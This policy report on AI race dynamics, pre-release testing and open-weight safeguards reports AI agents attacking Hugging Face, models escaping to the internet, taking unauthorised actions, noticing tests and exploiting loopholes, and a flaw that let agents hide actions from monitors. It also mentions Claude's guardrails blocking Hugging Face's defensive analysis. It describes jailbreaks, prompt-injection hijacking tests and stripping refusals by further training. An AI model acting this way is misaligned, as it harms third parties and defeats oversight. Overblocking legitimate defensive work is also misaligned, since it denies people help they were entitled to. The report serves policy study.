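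OpenAI's response after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long repairs can take. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Many of those involving Astra, its next major model, were still on hold in mid-August. The new monitoring also needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

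More time does not guarantee better tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Inconclusive tests can still be useful. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

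### Evidence that testing got shorter

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but by April 2025 sometimes gave them less than a week with new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a drop from months to days.

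This evidence concerns one company and is more than a year old. Better tools may also explain part of the fall in testing time from six months to a few days. The Decoder noted that a few days after the report, OpenAI published a new safety framework that combines automated tests with in-depth reviews. But automation mainly speeds up running test questions and helps much less with expert red-teaming or fixing problems, so it probably can't account for most of the fall.

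A company can also save time by testing for fewer things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under the new version, the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

In another disputed report, the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

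Astra is a more recent example of the pace. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling Astra out to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI must have started testing before 7 August to reach its first conclusion, and it spent some of the following weeks adding safeguards. Still, four weeks is a short time to make repairs, have experts attack the repaired system and make a second round of fixes.

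It is harder to show that competition causes weak preparation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists racing among the pressures that lead developers to deploy AI before testing it adequately. It also reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their preparation for extreme risks. No company did better than a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek scored zero. The grades fit the idea that companies trailing in a race take less care, but lack of money or simple neglect would also explain them.

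### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have linked their precautions directly to what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

1. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
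3. It would judge whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and go ahead only if it did not.
4. It would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The third condition is weaker than it looks, because once a rival's dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one may add little to the overall risk. In a hypothetical case, one company's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that rate 3. The first company could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Every other company with such a clause could do the same, so the least careful developer could in effect set the standard for all of them.

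The rival could also be a Chinese developer. If one published the weights of a model as dangerous as Mythos, OpenAI could cite the clause to loosen its own safeguards. An adoption-first policy in one country could therefore weaken precautions in the other. In 2026, however, OpenAI tightened its requirements.

Anthropic made a related change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the frontier-first claim that a lead makes caution possible, but it leaves a company free to continue in a close race, where the pressure to cut testing is greatest. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its lead was large enough.

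### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, both companies paused some of their work anyway. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber capability |
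| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run | Until 28 August | It wanted more evidence of safe behaviour first |
| Anthropic | Some training | It had resumed most work by 1 September | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |

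Incidents seem to have been the main cause of the pauses. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access immediately after the Hugging Face attack, weeks before it announced the August pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the same agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The September pause followed a further escape, in which a model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic also paused after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those incidents showed that badly prepared tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's testers had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards, and in one case someone had misconfigured an outside test environment so that it allowed internet access.

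There is some evidence that laboratories act cautiously before accidents as well as after them. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra partly because the model might have crossed a threshold the company had set in advance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of how pre-deployment testing should work, because OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model and accepted a delay. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, and OpenAI shelved the release planned for October.

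The effect of public pressure is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors dislike both delays and products that break into other people's computers, so the planned sales could have encouraged or discouraged a pause. Publicity may have influenced how the companies presented the pauses more than whether they paused.

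OpenAI's two general training pauses were also short, totaling 25 days, or about a seventh of a six-month American lead over China. They show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks to repair a specific fault, but not that it would stop for half a year because researchers were uneasy about a model that had not yet shown harmful behavior. However, OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays", which makes it unlikely that the August pause was merely symbolic.

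Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the repairs worked. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year, found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's own tests before it resumed training also found routes to the internet, though none that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

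OpenAI has since made some of the added caution permanent. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company said that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. It now also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. This is the best evidence that testing at OpenAI is less hurried than it reportedly was in 2025, although the company did not say how long the reviews take.

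### Market pressure and government policy

Even if companies did hurry their testing, national strategy was not necessarily the cause. City AM's account of OpenAI's shorter tests names three rivals, Google, Meta and xAI, all American. A company afraid of losing customers to Google would hurry even if China had no AI industry.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes other reasons why the market produces too little caution. When a company pays for safety research, its competitors benefit without paying. A company that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe also has less reason to prevent one, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. The second problem would remain even if the company had no competitors.

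The strongest evidence that government race policy matters comes from May 2026. After Mythos appeared, officials drafted an executive order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for up to 90 days of testing by national security agencies before release. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

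Commercial interests were also involved. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes last-minute calls to Trump from Sacks, Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, feared that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system and slow down releases. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the testing plan, so the industry was not united against slower releases. Scheduling may also have contributed to the postponement. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend.

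Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Under Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

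The cut from 90 days to 30 is the closest thing to a measurement of how race framing affected testing, but it is a poor one because both figures are upper limits in a voluntary scheme. Companies were also lobbying for a shorter period for their own reasons, so nobody can say how much of the 60-day difference was due to China.

The government has also slowed releases in the name of national security. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Later, Anthropic suspended two models under export controls, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6. So American policy on the AI race has not consistently shortened the time before release.

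On this evidence, commercial rivalry was probably enough to shorten testing, and the national race mainly gave the government a reason not to require more. An adoption-first government would face the same problem, since its companies would still compete to release first.

### Attempts to set a common floor

A minimum standard for all developers would mean that a careful company no longer lost ground by testing properly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, is the main federal attempt. It has four layers, as Kumari, in *US AI accord*, explains:

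- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports.

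None of these layers sets a minimum testing period. Kumari notes that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. One company could therefore spend months satisfying a demanding auditor while another satisfied a lenient one within a week. The accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it does little to reassure a company that fears its rivals will not keep to it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although she has a commercial interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI audits.

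Crowell &amp; Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord, which Trump described as "self-policing", with the June order, which at least gave the government a part in examining models. The government's existing testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Kahn adds that CAISI's experts may not have access to the classified information they might need. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation, by early February 2027, and could recommend stricter measures.

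Government testing of AI models before release seems to have political support. In a May 2026 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted such testing. Kahn reports that 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could help more with time pressure than an annual audit would. An evaluator inside the company can study a model during training, instead of waiting for a finished version and a few free days before the launch. The METR and Redwood review shows that outsiders with this kind of access can find weaknesses the company has missed. But so far the two companies have only made promises, and an evaluator who can report a problem may still have no power to delay a release.

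Companies cannot simply withdraw from state laws as they can from the accord. Illinois has an audit law, and New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models, as Pillsbury noted in June. A state requirement could in practice become a national minimum if Congress left the states free to act and companies found it easier to test every model to the strictest standard than to prepare a separate version for each state. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill that would create federal rules and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode state testing or audit requirements and put only voluntary commitments in their place, companies would no longer have to meet that minimum.

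Trout suggests instead that the government require the major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through one specialised insurer that they owned together. Because that insurer would have to pay for a disaster at any of its members, it would have good reason to demand proper testing from all of them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to emerge without government intervention. His scheme would leave out developers in other countries, as American audits and state laws mostly do. An American company could still argue that it was testing for months while a Chinese rival released a similar model in weeks.

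## Whether models promoted for worldwide adoption have weaker safeguards

Testing before release matters most when a developer cannot change its model afterwards. A developer that runs its model on its own computers and lets customers use it over the internet can keep correcting mistakes. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could see this because it oversees the systems Claude runs on. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it found to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

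A government that wants AI used everywhere has good reason to favor open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. But a downloaded model lacks much of the protection around a hosted one.

| Safeguard | The developer hosts the model | A user runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Customers cannot alter them, though some find ways around them | Present at first, but further training can remove them |
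| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can spot misuse and cut people off | The developer sees nothing |
| Repairs | Reach every customer at once | Reach only users who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible once people have copies |

Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's refusals, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is mainly concerned with highly motivated attackers. But only one person has to succeed because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, whoever alters a model can pass it on to many others. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings for altered models on Hugging Face. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint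 report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to be responsible for most misuse of frontier open weights. But a group with the hardware could remove a model's refusals and rent access to people without it.

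Safeguards can also weaken by accident. If a hospital trains an open-weight model further on its own harmless records, the model may become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Being able to adapt a model this way is one of the main attractions of open weights, so more adoption probably means more of these accidents.

Hosting a model does not make it safe either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. But the developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak after learning of it.

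### What the tests found

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their main finding on safeguards was that Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, including building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

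Kimi K3 was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure the most the models could do, so this test compares abilities, not safeguards.

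CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) does compare safeguards. Z.ai is the Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI first sent it 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

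CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model could send up to 300 messages per task, and CAISI counted how many it sent before a refusal or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards apparently respond more to openly malicious wording than to the work itself, so an attacker who doesn't reveal their purpose can get help.

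GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the test, and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored how willing the models were to answer and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much they would have helped anyone.

The nonprofit SaferAI reached a harsher verdict in August. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The cyber result agrees with CAISI's result on building exploits. The biology results differ more, perhaps because the two organizations worded their requests differently.

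The gap was larger in CAISI's first comparison, published in September 2025, which tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. It was also 12 times more likely to be hijacked, in which instructions hidden in text such as an email or document make an AI agent work against its user. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

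By July 2026, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI tailored to the model did work, but they took more attempts than against other open-weight models and fewer than against American closed models. The tests were not identical, but they suggest that Chinese developers can quickly improve their models' resistance to hijacking. Developers may also have more reason to prevent hijacking than to make their models refuse to help attackers, because hijacking harms their own customers, while the victims of those attackers are mostly strangers.

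### How far the comparisons can be trusted

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which wants other countries to buy American AI. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency in this position may choose tests on which American models do well. But CAISI praised GLM-5.2 in several places in its report on the model, and the British institute endorsed the findings on Kimi K3.

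The larger problem is that CAISI's safeguard tests of July 2026 covered the American closed models as the public gets them, with filters around them, while CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters. The results therefore combine the effects of refusal training and filters, so they cannot show whether Z.ai's training is worse than Anthropic's. For someone deciding which model to misuse, though, the combined effect is what matters.

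CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's hosted service might do better than the bare weights. In an audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research ran the model with and without its provider's filter, and warns that some of the refusal scores measured the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

CAISI's figures probably also understate the danger from open weights, because CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place and tested only what a user could get by asking. The percentages in these tests hardly matter once an attacker removes the refusals, since the danger then depends on what the model can do. The evidence on DeepSeek V4 is also incomplete, because CAISI's May evaluation covered its capability and cost but not its safeguards (CAISI, 2026).

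The American models in the 2025 test included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has open weights, so the test also doesn't cleanly compare open models with closed ones. As released, American open models may refuse more reliably than Chinese ones, but anyone who downloads them can still remove the refusals.

Safety plans are another way to compare developers. Zhipu and DeepSeek got the lowest grades from the Future of Life Institute in 2025, though the American companies also did badly. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI have since helped to write the detailed framework by Tse and colleagues. However, Z.ai publishes open weights, so it has an interest in showing that the risks are manageable.

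Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies follow such plans. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Z.ai published a ledger of software flaws one of its models had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. American federal law has no comprehensive requirement for companies to disclose incidents either, so much of what the public knows about OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures comes from what the companies chose to publish.

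### What a developer can do before release

An open-weight developer has to build safeguards into the weights, because it can't rely on any added later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the possible safeguards by stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks the most promising, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous has much less to reveal if its refusals are removed. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, tested this by training models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

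By comparison, the best methods for making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The attacks differed, so the ratio between the two figures is not precise, but keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems much more durable than making the model forget it later.

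Filtering removes a model's memory of a subject, but the filtered models could still reason about and use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, has 320 billion, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

Filtering is harder in cybersecurity, because a programmer repairing a flaw needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker exploiting it. Chinese developers have still begun to try something similar. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called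 the removal of offensive material from training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. The obvious next step is to test whether attackers could restore the missing skills by further training.

Developers can also test the worst case directly. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of these results.

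This kind of test assumes that somebody will remove the model's refusals and measures what it could do without them, which is the right approach for open weights. The *Singapore Consensus* likewise says that a worst-case assessment has to include further training by attackers. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and later attackers may have better methods and tools than its testers had. Comparing a model with other open-weight models can also hide a growing total danger, because each release looks acceptable if it adds only a little to what is already available.

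The release of GLM-5.3 shows what precautions a developer can take without such durable safeguards. In August 2026 Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing and safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted security partners took part in the testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

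Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added protections by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only if whoever operates the model chooses to run them. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the weights, and further training can remove them.

The delay probably helped mainly by giving defenders a two-week head start. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said it was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia works with Z.ai, so he is not a neutral observer, but the precedent still has some value.

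Two weeks may have been far too short. The House Homeland Security Committee says that in September an American frontier developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview out of general release because of its capabilities. The committee also reports that NIST, the federal standards agency that includes CAISI, identified Z.ai's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date. The comparison with Mythos Preview needs independent confirmation because it comes from a competitor and was relayed in a political report.

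If GLM-5.3 is as capable as a model that a rival refused to release even in hosted form, its release is hard to reconcile with the framework that Z.ai helped to publish three months later. In that framework, Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because it cannot control the weights after release.

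### Whether distillation leaves the safeguards behind

Many American officials believe that Chinese models got much of their ability through distillation, which is training on another model's answers. This process might not transfer the original model's safeguards. Suppose a developer collects a million answers from Claude, most of them solved mathematics problems and working code. A model trained on them learns to produce similar answers, but it learns little about refusing because the collection contains few refusals.

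A developer that trains its model on Claude's answers could include refusals, and the model would then learn to refuse some of the same requests. The developer could not copy Claude's filters, monitoring or account bans this way, because they are not in the answers. The model would probably have part of Claude's ability and whatever safeguards its developer decides to add.

Distillation can leave out some dangerous knowledge. If Claude refuses to explain how to alter a virus, the answers collected to train another model will not contain the explanation. General skill is harder to withhold, because a model that has learned to write and repair complex software has learned much of what it needs to attack software.

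CAISI's comparisons are consistent with the claim that distillation weakens safeguards, but they do not prove it. None compares a distilled model with an otherwise identical model that was not distilled, so weaker refusals could come from distillation or from the developer spending little on safety. GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests, which shows that weak safeguards are partly a developer's choice.

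In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones and lets China partly evade the limits on chips. Anthropic is a target of distillation and competes with the firms accused of it. If he is right, hosted American models also contribute to the spread of poorly safeguarded ones. Every time an American developer offers a more capable model to the public, rivals get better answers to train on, and they may publish the weights of the resulting models.

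### Whether adoption-first means less safeguarded

The tests support two narrow claims. An open-weight model run on its own has weaker safeguards than a hosted model with filters, and the Chinese open-weight models tested so far refuse less often than the American models tested alongside them. These results don't establish that adoption-first strategies in general spread models with weaker safeguards.

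A government can promote adoption through hosted services, as the United States does when it encourages other countries to use American cloud computing. An open-weight model can also reach most of its users through hosted services. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to smaller specialists, can offer such models to customers. A ministry using a hosted model could require its supplier to filter requests and keep records, whether the model was open or closed.

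This would protect against misuse by the ministry's own staff and against some accidents, but it would not stop a criminal who downloaded the same weights. Publishing the weights creates that danger, and later use of the model by hospitals and factories adds little to it. Amodei opposes proposals to stop American businesses from using Chinese open models, partly for a similar reason. He argues that the people likely to launch attacks are not legitimate American businesses.

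An adoption-first strategy can still indirectly lead developers to publish model weights. A developer may publish its weights to attract foreign users, and it has more reason to do so if its government measures success by downloads. Some of the users whom adoption-first governments most want to reach also need local copies, because their internet access is unreliable or they have to keep sensitive data on their own premises. Hosted services suit these users badly, so reaching them does conflict with keeping control of the model.

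Companies outside China also offer open-weight models, including OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter against restricting them, which 235 companies had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). The letter argued that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches that outsiders cannot detect. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers.

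The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are one-off decisions, and that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. It proposes that laboratories seeking legal protection for cooperating on security be required to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, but only after an independent evaluation of the risks. Such a policy would promote adoption and could require more testing than American law does now. Its safety would depend on whether the evaluators tested the models with their refusals removed.

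Some Chinese developers have become more cautious. Alibaba withheld the weights when it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model. Ding and Anderson link this and the cuts in cyber ability to a government proposal to ban the export of AI that can attack critical infrastructure. If the change lasts, the gap that CAISI measured in July 2026 may be a poor guide to the models China promotes in 2027. But the change cannot affect copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

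Strong safeguards can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on Claude models blocked its attempts to analyse the attackers' code because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. Researchers also need access to a model's parameters for some work on how it reaches its answers, and outside testers can examine an open model without the developer's permission. However, attackers benefit from the same access and may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

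The companies argue in their letter that open models broaden defensive capability. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence took years to deploy. His conclusion suits his commercial interest, but the Hugging Face case doesn't refute it, because defenders can't patch people's immune systems the way they patch software. Filtering training data is also easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, since a hospital or factory that adopts an open model rarely needs it to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

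## How many actors can reach dangerous capabilities, and how fast defences follow

Suppose N people or groups can reach a dangerous AI capability, and each independently has the same yearly chance p of using it to cause a disaster. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The main worry about spreading AI widely is that a risk too small to notice in one actor becomes large when there are thousands.

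| Actors with the capability | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

If N actors each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total yearly risk is roughly N times p, as long as that risk is small. If a capability spreads from ten actors to a thousand, defences have to make each actor a hundred times less likely to succeed to keep the yearly risk at 1 percent. An adoption-first strategy that spreads dangerous capabilities is therefore safe only if p falls about as fast as N rises.

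### Where the formula misleads

Real actors' chances of success are correlated because they use the same few models, copy each other's methods and run into the same defences. Suppose a thousand actors face a defence that has an even chance of stopping them all, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of success if it fails. Each actor's average chance of success, p, is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster is 43 percent, down from 63 percent for independent actors. The expected number of disasters is still about one a year, so a year in which the defence fails will probably bring more than one.

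Most people with access to AI have no wish to kill anyone. Suppose ten million people use a model and one in a million of them would attempt mass murder in a given year. If each of those ten attackers has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the yearly risk of a successful attack is about 1 percent. With a hundred million users it would be 9.5 percent, but only if the new users were as likely to attempt mass murder as the existing ones. Nurses and factory managers whose employers adopt AI are probably less likely to, so the number of dangerous actors would grow much more slowly than the number of users.

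Finally, p depends on obstacles outside AI. Someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and must avoid attracting the police.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if such obstacles disappeared. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because others would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal. Somebody would have destroyed a city, and then somebody else would have destroyed another. Bostrom calls the people who would do this even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual".

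Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping crimes in advance and at solving global problems together. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

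A technology can be harder to use than the glass-and-battery bomb and still be catastrophic if one success does enough damage. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year of work. Most cities would probably survive if the result were one small nuclear device, but civilisation would probably be gone within a few years if it were a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. The numbers argument is therefore more worrying for biology than for hacking, where an attacker would usually need many successes, or one very unusual success, to cause a catastrophe.

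Preventing the worst cases might take constant surveillance of everybody, which many people would itself consider a disaster. But Bostrom also points out that a vulnerability is removed once people can afford a technology that protects against it. So it matters how long a dangerous capability takes to spread and whether the protection arrives first.

### How quickly open models catch up

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that did as well on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, so it lagged by four months.

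The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests of general ability. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The main source for hacking alone is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier and later estimates.

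| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Between 2025 and mid-2026 the general lag grew slightly while the cyber lag shrank, so there is no clear trend.

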